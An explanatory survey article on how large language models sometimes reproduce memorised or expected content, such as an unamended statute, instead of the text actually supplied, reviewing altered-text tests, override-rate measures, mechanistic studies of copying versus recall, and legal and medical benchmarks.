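# When language models substitute expected content for what a text literally says

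## What it means to read the expected text instead of the written one

Prior-driven misreading is an error in which a large language model is given a text and produces the content its training led it to predict instead of the content on the page. A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece. Lawyers, doctors and officials now use these programs to summarise, quote or apply contracts, guidelines and rules. The error is hardest to notice when a document differs from a familiar version by only a word or two, because the output looks right to anyone who remembers the familiar version.

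Suppose that, under a statute, an agency "shall" publish a yearly list of licensed firms, and the legislature changes "shall" to "may". A lawyer gives a language model the amended section and asks for its exact text. The model returns the section word for word, except that it writes "shall" instead of "may". The answer restores a duty that the legislature abolished, and nothing in it signals the change. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) made similar changes to the United States Code for *BLT*, a set of test questions on basic legal text, and found that several models returned the unamended law.

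The supplied text is the document, rule or question that someone gives the model for the task, in this case the amended section. The memorised version is the familiar wording or answer that the model learned in training, in this case the older wording. When the two support different answers, researchers call this a knowledge conflict.

### Why a familiar passage pulls on the output

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this next-token prediction as the primary training objective. In post-training, the model learns to follow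 instructions and to give the kind of answer people prefer.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains for a legal audience that a model's weights hold statistical relationships learned from the training text, not a library of documents. For some passages, those relationships are so strong that the model can reproduce the original verbatim or nearly so. A well-known statute may be one of them. After the model has written "the agency", the weights favour "shall" because that word came next in the copies the model was trained on.

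This expectation is the prior, which the model learns in training. Let *q* be a question, *c* the supplied text and *a* a possible answer. The prior is p(*a* | *q*), the probability the model gives to *a* when the prompt contains only the question. Adding the text to the prompt changes this to p(*a* | *q*, *c*). A model that follows the text puts nearly all of the probability on the answer that *c* supports, however unlikely that answer was under the prior. Misreading occurs when a strong prior persists even though the text contradicts it.

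Even when a task has exactly one right answer, as copying does, a language model can do worse if that answer is improbable. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted this, arguing that next-word training leaves a model sensitive to the probability of the answer it has to produce, even in a deterministic task, and less sensitive to the probability of the input. Ciphers gave a clean test of this prediction. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. These figures establish the effect, but they come from an old model and concern sentences that are plausible in general, whereas a much-copied statute is an extreme case of likely text.

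### What the term covers and what it leaves out

An output counts as a prior-driven misreading when it matches the memorised or expected content and the supplied text clearly contains something else. Several other errors look much the same to a user but don't count, because they don't match the expected content.

A model may invent content rather than misread existing wording, for example by reporting a fine in a statute that sets none. Researchers usually call this hallucination, but the word has no settled meaning. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) traces its use from output unfaithful to a source, to output untrue of the world, to any error stated with misplaced confidence. Kim, Gal and colleagues propose sorting confident errors by rephrasing the question. They call an error a semantic illusion if some equivalent phrasing produces the correct answer,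 and a confabulation if none does, in which case they suspect that the model lacks the knowledge or cannot retrieve it. This division is useful for questions answered from memory, but it does not pick out cases where a model substitutes expected content for the text. In the statute example, missing knowledge cannot be the cause because the correct answer is in the prompt, and a rephrasing test does not record whether the wrong answer was the familiar one.

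A model may also fail to find the right passage. Blair-Stanek and colleagues describe an early case in which GPT-3 had the text of section 152 of the US tax code in its prompt and had to decide whether a relationship fell under section 152(d)(2)(C). It instead used the wording of section 152(d)(2)(D), which was also in the supplied text, and gave the wrong answer.

Agreement with a user's opinion has yet another origin. If the lawyer writes "I'm sure this section still has 'shall' in it" and the model concurs, the expectation came from the prompt, and training need not have contributed anything specific to that statute. Two lawyers can also reasonably disagree about the amended section's legal effect, since courts have at times read "may" as imposing a duty, but they cannot disagree about which word is printed there. A test for misreading must therefore use a question that the wording settles.

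### Faithfulness and factuality

An output is faithful if it agrees with the supplied text and factual if it agrees with the world, so it can be one without the other. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student's work that describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period. When a user asks for a summary of the work, the model describes him as a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. The summary is factual but unfaithful, and a teacher who relied on it would never learn of the student's mistake.

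| | Output is factual | Output is not factual |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is faithful** | Source: Confucius was Chinese. Summary: Confucius was Chinese. | Source: Confucius was American. Summary: Confucius was American. |
| **Output is unfaithful** | Source: Confucius was American. Summary: Confucius was Chinese. | Source: Confucius was Chinese. Summary: Confucius was American. |

Li and colleagues use "harmful factuality" only for summaries that are true but unfaithful. Prior-driven misreading is broader, because what a model expects may be false. If a researcher changes "shall" to "may" in a copy of a statute as an experiment, a model that answers "shall" is unfaithful to the prompt but correct about the law in force. If the legislature made that change last month, the same answer is both unfaithful and false. The model makes the same error in both cases, but checking its output against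 the facts would catch only the second.

Whether an unfaithful correction does any harm depends on the task. Someone who wants to know where Confucius lived is better off with the truth, but someone marking the essay, auditing accounts or preparing a document as evidence needs the text with its errors intact.

### The altered-text test

When the supplied text matches the version a model has memorised, a correct answer could have come from either. To address this, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared the internal states of nine models with and without a passage in the prompt. They used the difference to separate passages that had been in the training data from passages written later. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, their method averaged 0.84, against 0.57 for the best method based on the probability the model assigned to the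 text. They state that their method detects prior exposure to a passage but does not establish which source a particular answer came from.

The altered-text test is simpler and makes the two sources disagree. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) describes one version.

1. Take a familiar passage and a question that it answers. Their example is a passage on the American declaration of war on Germany in April 1917, with the question of whom the US fought in the First World War.
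2. Change one element wherever it occurs. "Germany" becomes "Taiwan". In their notation the item (*q*, *a*, *c*) becomes (*q*, *a′*, *c′*): same question, new answer, new passage.
3. Give the model the altered passage and the unchanged question.
4. Score the reply. "Taiwan" is text-following, "Germany" is memory-following, and anything else, such as "France", is other.

The override rate is the share of altered items on which the model gives the answer that belongs to the memorised version:

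override rate = memory-following ÷ (memory-following + text-following + other)

Longpre and colleagues report a measure related to the override rate, the memorization ratio, which leaves "other" answers out of the denominator. The difference can be large. If a model gives 20 answers that follow its memory, 50 that follow the text and 30 others, its override rate is 20% and its memorization ratio is 20 ÷ 70, or about 29%. Anyone comparing figures from two studies has to check which measure each study used.

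Longer outputs in the "other" group also need closer examination. Li and colleagues separate summaries that contain both the altered name and the original from summaries that contain neither. A summary that reports the essay's claim about an American Confucius and adds that he was Chinese contains both, and for many purposes it is the best available answer. A summary that omits his nationality contains neither and leaves the conflict unresolved.

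Altering passages automatically produces some bad test items. When Longpre and colleagues had people read passages in which the answer had been replaced with another of the same type, the readers picked out the substituted answer 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the original answer in unaltered passages. Some of a model's apparent failures on such a set will therefore be due to faulty items.

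### Controls

A tester first needs the model's score on the unaltered text, because otherwise inability to do the task can look like reliance on memory. In the shortest version of the legal test, for instance, GPT-3.5-turbo got 44 of 100 altered statutes wrong, but it never returned the old wording, and it got 48 wrong when the statutes were unaltered. Longpre and colleagues addressed this by counting only items the model had answered correctly before the change.

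A version of the task that uses nonce words shows how hard it is when the model cannot rely on memory. Nonce words are invented, so the model can have no prior about them. Blair-Stanek and colleagues generated whole statutes from such words, including one in which "roussiont" means "any dicemercu or any accodpoileare", and asked GPT-4 where the term was defined. It cited subsection (b), but the definition was in subsection (c). Memory of another statute cannot explain this error. Without this control, a tester may blame memory for errors caused by a document's layout or length.

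The invented version has to match the real one in structure for the comparison to be useful. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemoReason* that an earlier benchmark used different passages and questions for its real and invented sets, which could by itself explain the gap in scores. They built matched pairs from 100 Wikipedia introductions, replacing people, places, numbers and dates while keeping totals consistent and events in order. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, all nine models they tested scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the invented versions.

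Tighidet and colleagues found that only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers reproduced the real-world one, so that drop is not proof that the models recite remembered answers. Familiar material seems to help a model reason, and removing it lowers accuracy even when the model does not fall back on what it remembers. Measuring an override rate therefore requires checking the content of the wrong answers, because accuracy can fall with almost no overriding. The low rate of remembered answers may not apply to other passages, because replacing every name leaves little in the text to call up the original. Accuracy was lower still when the researchers replaced only about half of the names and numbers, which left familiar names in altered relations.

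The remaining control is to check that the model knows the original. A model cannot fall back on a version it never learned, so a low override rate on obscure texts may reflect ignorance rather than careful reading. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) notes that the memorization ratio cannot distinguish the two. The simplest check is to ask the question without the passage. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), which removed the trick from well-known riddles, used a more demanding check, giving each model the first 40% of the original riddle and asking for the rest verbatim. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Stronger recall of a riddle was associated with higher odds of solving the original (odds ratio 1.43) and lower odds of solving the altered version (0.76). General weakness at riddles would have moved both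 odds in the same direction, so this result is better evidence that models relied on memory than a drop in accuracy could be.

### The human parallel

People also miss errors in familiar sentences. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most answer "two", although they know Noah built it. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) recount in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* that Erickson and Mattson, who first demonstrated this "Moses illusion" in 1981, got such answers 52.3% of the time, and that the effect disappeared with an unrelated name such as Nixon. In Speckmann and Unkelbach's own experiments, people still erred on about half of the distorted questions when "can't say" was among the options, and paying for correct answers helped only a little.

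*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, lists the illusion among the human biases with clear parallels in these models. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), GPT-3-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell for 72% of similar questions. The similarity is in outward behaviour, and it has limits. A person who answers "two" has failed to use something they know, whereas a model that reports "shall" has used something it learned when the task required setting it aside. The riddle experiment suggests another difference, since its human participants did better on the altered riddles than on the genuine ones and the models did worse. But Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the participants mostly had no memorised version to fall back on, which weakens the contrast.

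## How supplied text and memory compete, and which one wins

A reader who finds "may" where every earlier copy of a section has "shall" has good reason to suspect a typing error. People often correct one another's slips this way, and they are usually right. But the same reasoning gives the wrong answer when the question is what the page says. A calculation with invented numbers shows why.

### Guessing what a writer meant

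Suppose a clerk retypes the section about the agency's list of firms. Before looking at the page, a lawyer puts the probability that the clerk meant "shall" at 0.999 and the probability that the clerk meant "may" at 0.001. A clerk who means one of these words types the other 1% of the time. The page shows "may". Bayes' rule, which combines a prior with new evidence, gives:

P(clerk meant "shall" | page shows "may") = (0.999 × 0.01) ÷ (0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 0.91

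The chance that the clerk meant "shall" and slipped is 0.999 × 0.01, and the chance that the clerk meant "may" and typed it correctly is 0.001 × 0.99. Slips are rare, but on these figures clerks who mean "may" are rarer, so "shall" is the better guess about the clerk's intention.

The guess depends on these figures. If proofreaders cut the slip rate to 1 in 100,000, as one might hope for an official edition, the probability of "shall" falls from 91% to 1%. Repetition also lowers it. At the original slip rate, if the word occurs twice and the page shows "may" both times, the clerk must have slipped twice, and the probability is about 9%, assuming the slips are independent. With three occurrences it is about 0.1%. The prior of 0.999 also comes from copies made before the amendment, so it is least reliable when a lawyer most needs to check the text.

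If the lawyer asks which word the section contains, the answer is "may", whatever the clerk meant and however strongly the model expects "shall". A careful assistant would report "may" and could add that it looks like a misprint. An assistant that reports "shall" answers a question about what the clerk meant, and the lawyer can't see from that answer that there may be a misprint.

### Copying and recall inside the model

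Taking logarithms turns the calculation into a sum. The prior adds ln(999), or about 6.9, in favour of "shall", and the page adds ln(99), or about 4.6, in favour of "may". "Shall" leads by 2.3, or odds of about 10 to 1. A language model also scores each candidate for the next word by adding up contributions for and against it, but these contributions may not have the sizes a careful reader would give them.

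The models in these studies are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time and holds much of what the model has memorised about the world. Every component adds its output to a running total, which the model finally converts into a score for each token, called a logit. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. If the logit for "shall" is 1 point higher than the logit for "may", and all other tokens have negligible probability, the probability of "shall" is 73%. A model set to pick the most likely token will then always write "shall", so a small difference in logits can produce the same error every time.

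Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used prompts that misstate a capital city, typically by stating that the capital of Poland is London and then asking for the capital of Poland. For each attention head, they calculated how much its output raised the logit of the supplied city relative to the memorised one. In Pythia-1.4b, a small research model with 384 heads, one head consistently favoured the memorised city. When they reversed that head's effect by multiplying its output by −0.7, the model gave the supplied city on 88% of about 63,000 prompts and the memorised city on 4%. Pushing the model towards the memorised city was harder.

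An attention head can favour a remembered fact over the supplied text just by suppressing the supplied word. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model continued 96% of them with the supplied word, in this case "Google". Two heads accounted for about 70% of the effect against the supplied word. Both drew on "Google" and lowered its logit without raising that of "Apple". Multiplying the weight these heads gave to the supplied word by five raised the share of factual completions from 4% to 50%.

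The supplied text can also suppress recall. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, studied models that accept both text and images. Each prompt contained a false statement about a celebrity, building or artwork, followed by the subject's name or picture and a question about the falsified fact. They kept only subjects the model could identify and facts it could recall when nothing contradicted them.

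Normally, feed-forward networks in the early and middle layers begin retrieving facts at the position of the subject's name. Paraselli and colleagues suspected that attention from the name back to the false statement suppresses this retrieval. When they blocked that attention, the models shifted strongly towards the memorised answer. Most of the shift disappeared when they also restored the feed-forward outputs from an undisturbed run. The supplied text therefore wins partly because it stops recall early, before much of the memorised fact has been retrieved.

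When a picture shows the subject instead of the text naming it, the model identifies the subject too late for the false statement to block recall. Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, gave the memorised country for a building on 2% of prompts that named the building and on 83% of prompts that showed it. In these experiments, the same false statement overrode memory or failed to, depending on how early the model could connect it to its subject.

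### How far a few components decide the outcome

The explanation that a few attention heads oppose each other fits small, old models best. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the work of Ortu and colleagues and confirmed most of it for GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 Meta model, they found that heads were much less specialised. Disabling its strongest copying head, or boosting the two heads that most promoted the factual answer, raised factual completions only from 15% to 22%.

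Dotsinski and colleagues also found a flaw in the original prompts. Over half concerned cars or computers, and many named products such as "Microsoft Office 2007", where the correct company is already part of the product's name. Boosting the two GPT-2 heads made the fact win over the copied word in these subject areas, but not in most others. The original prompts also repeat a sentence almost word for word, which makes the model more likely to finish it the same way. When they turned the second sentence into a question, GPT-2 small gave the fact about half the time instead of 5%, with no change to its internals.

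Whether an attention head acts as a "copying head" can depend on the prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) compared one-line false statements with coherent passages making the same false claim. Half of the heads that most strongly favoured the text when given the one-line statements favoured memory when given the passages. Switching off a fixed list of "memory heads" is therefore an unreliable way to make a model follow the supplied text.

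A model's overall internal state may contain something like a single setting for whether to follow the text, even where no individual head is responsible for it. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) describes models fine-tuned to answer from either the text or prior knowledge, as instructed. In each model, a single direction in the internal state of one layer encoded which source the model was following. Moving the state along that direction changed the source, and the same direction worked in related models without the fine-tuning.

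Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, looked for such a setting in three models with one to two billion parameters. They compared the internal states produced by two kinds of sentence, one that made a false claim relevant to the question and one that merely mentioned the false answer in passing. They then added multiples of the average difference to the model's state. A multiple of 3 was enough to make the models copy from the text, and it worked at several positions in the prompt. Getting them to answer from memory again took a multiple of 30, worked only at the position of the false answer, and made the output less fluent.

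The paper's title says that copying is easier to induce than recall, meaning that it takes less force. On one question set, steering Gemma2-2B towards recall produced the true answer in up to 66% of cases, while steering it towards copying produced the supplied answer in up to 34%. These percentages can't be compared fairly, because the recall experiment started from prompts with authoritative false statements and the copying experiment from prompts with vague ones.

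### What tips the balance on questions of fact

Experiments inside a model can explain how one answer beats another, but measuring how often memory wins in practice requires tests with altered text. Longpre and colleagues produced the first general findings by fine-tuning T5, a family of Google models, on a set of questions and then swapping entities in the passages. Larger models had more to remember and relied on it more. On questions from the training set, or with answers that appeared in it, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

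The researchers also trained some models with passages that often lacked the answer, and these models relied on memory more often when a passage contradicted it. A model can evidently learn how far to rely on a document from how useful documents were in training. Models also favoured memory when the altered answer was absurd. When a passage replaced a date or number with a name or place, they gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.

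In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each question came with a source document containing the answer, which they altered to varying degrees. Most altered numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, and altered names ranged from near matches to jokes. When its remembered answer was right and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer in 61% of cases, the remembered answer in 33% and something else in 7%. Claude Opus gave the document's answer in 31% of such cases, the remembered answer in 59% and something else in 10%.

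Wu and colleagues count Claude Opus as the better model because it resisted documents that were wrong. But its override rate was 59%, against 33% for GPT-4o, so it was less suitable for someone who wanted to know what the documents said.

The more confident a model was in its prior answer, the one it gave without a document, the less often it followed the document. Confidence here is the average probability the model gave to the tokens of that prior answer. Each rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the rate of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject and model. Bayes' rule predicts an effect in this direction, but the effect is modest at the lower end of that range.

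The size of the alteration also mattered. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation. The source gave 30 mg, but without the source GPT-4o answered 20 mg. When the document gave the original 30 mg or an altered figure of 45 mg, the model adopted it. When the document gave a less believable figure of 3, 12 or 300 mg, the model rejected it as an error and returned to its own incorrect answer of 20 mg.

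Ortu and colleagues found a seemingly opposite pattern: models favoured the memorised word more often when the supplied word was similar to it. Pythia 6.9B did so in almost 45% of the most similar tenth of cases. The two studies measure closeness differently. In *ClashEval*, a small alteration is one that leaves the document believable. Ortu and colleagues compared words by how alike their typical contexts are, which makes "Apple" and "Google" close whether or not the sentence is plausible. Changing "shall" to "may" in a statute is a small change by both measures, since the statute remains believable and the words are closely related. The *ClashEval* result therefore suggests that a model will accept the amendment, while Ortu and colleagues' result suggests that it will miss it. Neither study used legal text, and which outcome is more likely remains unsettled.

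### Results on newer models

Newer models often follow the text almost completely. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, pairing each question with a one-sentence "document" that gave a false answer. Their subjects ranged from obscure to famous, as measured by Wikipedia page views. When the prompt contained only the false sentence and the question, four of the five models gave the false answer at least 94% of the time even for the best-known subjects.

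In another condition, the model first answered the question from memory, then received a message saying that a new source disagreed and giving the false sentence. Models followed the text less often in this condition, especially for well-known subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer for 95% of obscure subjects but 72% of famous ones. A final experiment, on 100 of the questions, varied the instruction. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, they differed widely in how often they followed it.

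| Model | Document alone, well-known subjects | After the model's own earlier answer, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

The figures show how often each model gave the document's answer. The last column excludes replies that matched neither the document's answer nor the memorized one, so its figures can be compared with the memorization ratio but not with the override rate. In the condition with an earlier answer, DeepSeek V3 gave neither answer about a quarter of the time, so its 43.4% does not mean that it answered from memory the rest of the time.

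The models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so on many items they had no correct memory for the document to override. In the condition with an earlier answer, the prompt contained that answer, so some of the models' resistance may have come from staying consistent with the conversation. The gap between obscure and famous subjects is better evidence that memory affected the answers. The false sentences were also standalone claims, whereas an amended statute changes a passage the model may have memorized almost word for word.

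The figures are very different when researchers keep only facts that a model demonstrably knows. In the text-only half of the experiment by Paraselli and colleagues, the override rate for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B was 81% for a building's country and 1% for a celebrity's birth year. For Mistral's Ministral-3-14B, the rates were 91% and 7%. This may be because a building's name can suggest its country, while a celebrity's name doesn't indicate a birth year. A single override rate for a model hides these large differences between kinds of fact.

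Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the 2023 capital-city experiment on 31 models and added five other kinds of fact. On average, the models gave the memorised answer rather than the supplied one 58% of the time for official languages, 30% for capitals and 7% for company founders. The figure for founders is low partly because small models could not name many founders from memory. Larger models again relied more on memory for every kind of fact. 17 of the 31 models gave more memorised answers for well-known countries, but this effect disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models, perhaps because they were trained on enough text to memorise even obscure capitals well.

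Post-training had no consistent effect. It lowered the rate of memorised answers by 13 percentage points on average in Qwen3 and raised it by 21 in the instruction-following version of Ministral-3. The wording of the question could have a larger effect. Changes such as replacing the question-and-answer format with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" kept the false statement the same but shifted the rate of memorised answers by up to 80 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, and up to 95 according to its results. An override rate measured with one prompt template is therefore a poor guide to the same model's rate with another.

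### Medical trials with impossible treatments

The strongest evidence that models follow a text that conflicts with their memory comes from medicine. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) built a dataset, MedCounterFact, from questions about clinical trials. Each question asks whether an outcome under a treatment was higher than, lower than or the same as under a comparator. It comes with the reports of the randomised trials that experts used to answer it in a Cochrane review, a systematic summary of medical evidence. The researchers kept 203 questions that the trials answer clearly and replaced the treatment in four ways.

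| Replacement | Examples | What the model must set aside to accept the text |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce word | "blirbex" | Nothing |
| Another medical treatment | penicillin, insulin | Knowledge of what the treatment is for |
| Everyday object | bowling ball, SIM card | Common sense |
| Toxic or illicit substance | mustard gas, heroin | Basic medical knowledge and safety training |

GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, replaced every mention of the treatment in the question and the trials. It refused in three of the toxic cases, which left 809 altered items. Mo and colleagues then tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters and a smaller model with medical training. The models could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain".

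Without the trial reports, the models often answered "uncertain" about the strange treatments, so they had some relevant knowledge. With the reports, they gave largely the same answers as for the real treatments, and this was about equally true of toxic substances and nonce words. The result held when the models could answer freely instead of choosing from the four options. Prompting them to be sceptical helped only a little, and swapping the real treatment for a replacement still raised the rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average in every model. Larger models were no more sensitive to the replacement than smaller ones, and neither reasoning training nor medical training made much difference.

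The models' written reasoning occasionally reflected the problem. One response cast doubt on a trial's reliability because cocaine would not be part of an HIV treatment. Another included the suggestion that "SIM card" might refer to a flat, possibly absorbable material. A third calculated the difference between the "ladder" group and the standard group without comment, as was usual. When the treatment was a toxic substance and the trials were in the prompt, up to 80% of responses contained no indication that anything was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the responses, and people who checked a sample of 70 found that 90% of its labels were correct.

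These answers were faithful to the altered reports, but Mo and colleagues worry that a patient could read one as advice. A model that accepted the text did not always recommend poison, because the correct answer to 46% of the questions was that there was "no difference" between the substance and the alternative.

MedCounterFact also falls short of a full altered-text test, because the researchers changed the name of the treatment but not the results of the trial. A model that recognised the original trial and remembered its outcome would give the same answer as one that read the altered report. The study shows that the models reported trials in which the treatment was a bowling ball, despite knowing what a bowling ball is, but it cannot show whether they would have followed the text if the trial's result had changed.

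### Why memory wins in some tests and loses in others

Consistent replacement is one possible explanation, since a strange word is probably a mistake if it appears once but probably not if it appears in every sentence. Mo and colleagues tracked how Qwen2.5-7B internally represented the word "toaster" as it read the altered trials. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish the model's representations of everyday objects from those of medical treatments, and after about six mentions it classed "toaster" as a treatment. The full shift did not occur when they scattered the word through random sentences from other trials, so repetition alone was not enough. The sentences had to describe a toaster as a treatment. This evidence comes from one word in one fairly small model, and it concerns the model's internal state more than its answers.

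Consistency cannot be sufficient either, because Longpre and colleagues also replaced every mention of the answer in their passages, and their models still often gave the original. One difference is that they left the question unchanged. Models associate "Who did the US fight in the First World War?" with "Germany" whatever the passage says, but they have no particular trial result to associate with a question about the effect of a bowling ball on blood pressure. Tighidet and colleagues found lower accuracy with partial replacement, but this supports the consistency explanation only loosely, since accuracy can drop without memory overriding the text.

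Fouilhé and colleagues tested explicit supporting evidence more broadly by replacing the one-line false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same claim. The probability of the supplied answer rose in all 31 models, by between 1 and 57 percentage points (median 19). Length alone does not explain the increase. Unrelated prose about plant cells, placed between the statement and the question, raised that probability in larger Pythia models but lowered it by as much as 39 points in one Ministral-3 model. A trial report gives methods, patient numbers and results, so MedCounterFact had far more of this support than a bare false sentence does.

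The instruction has the largest measured effect on whether a model follows the supplied text or its memory. Jeripity Venkata found that models told to use only the document followed it essentially 100% of the time, and that telling them to use their own knowledge instead lowered the rate by 29 to 94 percentage points. MedCounterFact questions direct the model to the studies in the prompt, which helps to explain why the models reported trials of mustard gas without objecting. The effect of the instruction does not explain an error in a task that already asks for the exact words of a text.

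The confidence slopes in *ClashEval* and the gap between famous and obscure subjects both indicate that the strength of the prior clearly matters when a question has one well-known answer. It made little difference in MedCounterFact, where results for mustard gas were similar to those for an invented word. These findings are compatible if the effect depends on whether the prior supplies a specific rival answer. A model that has learned "Warsaw" can substitute it for "London", whereas a model that has learned that mustard gas is poisonous has a reason to doubt the report but no alternative figure for the trial's outcome. This explanation is a conjecture, because none of these experiments varied the two kinds of prior separately.

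The amended statute is a harder case than MedCounterFact on all of these counts except the instruction. Only one word is changed, no surrounding passage supports the change, and there is a specific word, "shall", that the model could substitute. The fact that nine models accepted a trial of bowling balls is therefore weak evidence that they would detect the amendment.

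## Copying, quoting and transcribing text that differs from the familiar version

Copying a text requires no judgement about whether it is true or plausible. The correct output is already in the prompt, so a tester can compare the model's output with it character by character. If the model produces the familiar wording instead, the difficulty of the subject cannot be the reason.

### Returning the law as it stood before an amendment

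Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave each model one or more sections of the United States Code and asked for the exact text of one subsection. They chose only subsections without further subdivisions, so that there was no doubt about where the answer should end. For the amended version of the task, a program first made one small change to the subsection. It worked down this list and made the first edit that the wording allowed:

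1. Add 1 to the last number or subtract 1 from it (but never turn 1 into 2 or 2 into 1, because nouns would then have to change between singular and plural).
2. Change the letter in the last cross-reference, for example from "(D)" to "(A)".
3. Change the last "and" to "or", or the reverse.
4. Change the last "shall" to "may", or the reverse.
5. Insert "unless otherwise provided by section 101," at the start.

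The program therefore swapped "shall" and "may" only in subsections that had no suitable number, cross-reference, "and" or "or" to change. The published counts combine all five kinds of edit, so they don't include a separate rate for the change in the licensing agency example.

On 1,000 prompts containing amended law, each short enough for a 4,000-token window, GPT-4-turbo returned the unamended law 44 times, Claude-2.1 17 times, GPT-4o 10 times and Google's chat-bison-32k 4 times. A smaller set of 100 prompts per task allows a comparison with unaltered law.

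| Model | Unaltered subsection copied correctly | Amended subsection copied correctly | Old law returned instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52 | 56 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 93 | 93 | 0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 84 | 77 | 7 |
| chat-bison-32k | 90 | 89 | 1 |
| Claude-2.1 | 87 | 87 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 94 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97 | 97 | 0 |

Only GPT-4-turbo did clearly worse on amended law. Its accuracy fell by 7 points, and it returned the old wording 7 times, although with 100 prompts the exact match may be a coincidence. Even for this model, 16 of the 23 wrong answers on amended items were not the old law. Across all models, many of the errors were text from the wrong subsection.

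The researchers also lengthened the prompts with other sections of the Code. GPT-4o copied 94 of 100 amended subsections correctly in the shortest version, 44 when the prompts filled a 32,000-token window and 28 at 128,000 tokens. It returned the old law 0, 6 and 1 times respectively. These low counts are partly misleading, because a model that copies the wrong subsection cannot restore the old wording of the right one. The memorization ratio corrects for this by leaving out other errors. At 32,000 tokens it was 6 ÷ (6 + 44), or 12%, for GPT-4o and 6 ÷ (6 + 56), or about 10%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was zero for both models in the shortest version. Long prompts may therefore make reversion more likely, but each of these ratios rests on only six reversions, and GPT-4o's fell back to 2% at 64,000 tokens.

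Blair-Stanek and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 9,900 examples covering all eleven tasks in their benchmark, and its accuracy rose from 56% to 100% on amended law and from 52% to 100% on unaltered law. The training taught it to find the right subsection and copy it. GPT-3.5-turbo had never returned the old law, even before fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same training would stop GPT-4-turbo from restoring old wording.

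All these models date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may also have had an advantage, because the test items went online in November 2023, several months before those models' training data ends. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often a model released in 2026 would return repealed wording.

### Copying errors that no memory explains

Returning text from the wrong subsection is a copying error, but it need not involve the prior. In a clearer example from the same benchmark, the researchers renumbered the lines on pages from witness depositions and asked for the text of a particular line. GPT-4o made errors on 13% of the one-page excerpts. When asked for line 7 of a 15-line excerpt, it returned line 6. Memory of the deposition doesn't explain this error, because line 6 was also in the prompt and the model copied it accurately.

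Like nonce words, meaningless strings isolate this kind of failure. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to copy strings of lower-case letters. The models copied random strings almost perfectly, but with long runs of the same letter they often wrote far too many letters or stopped too soon. Given 300 copies of a single letter, versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 variously wrote too many, stopped early or returned nothing.

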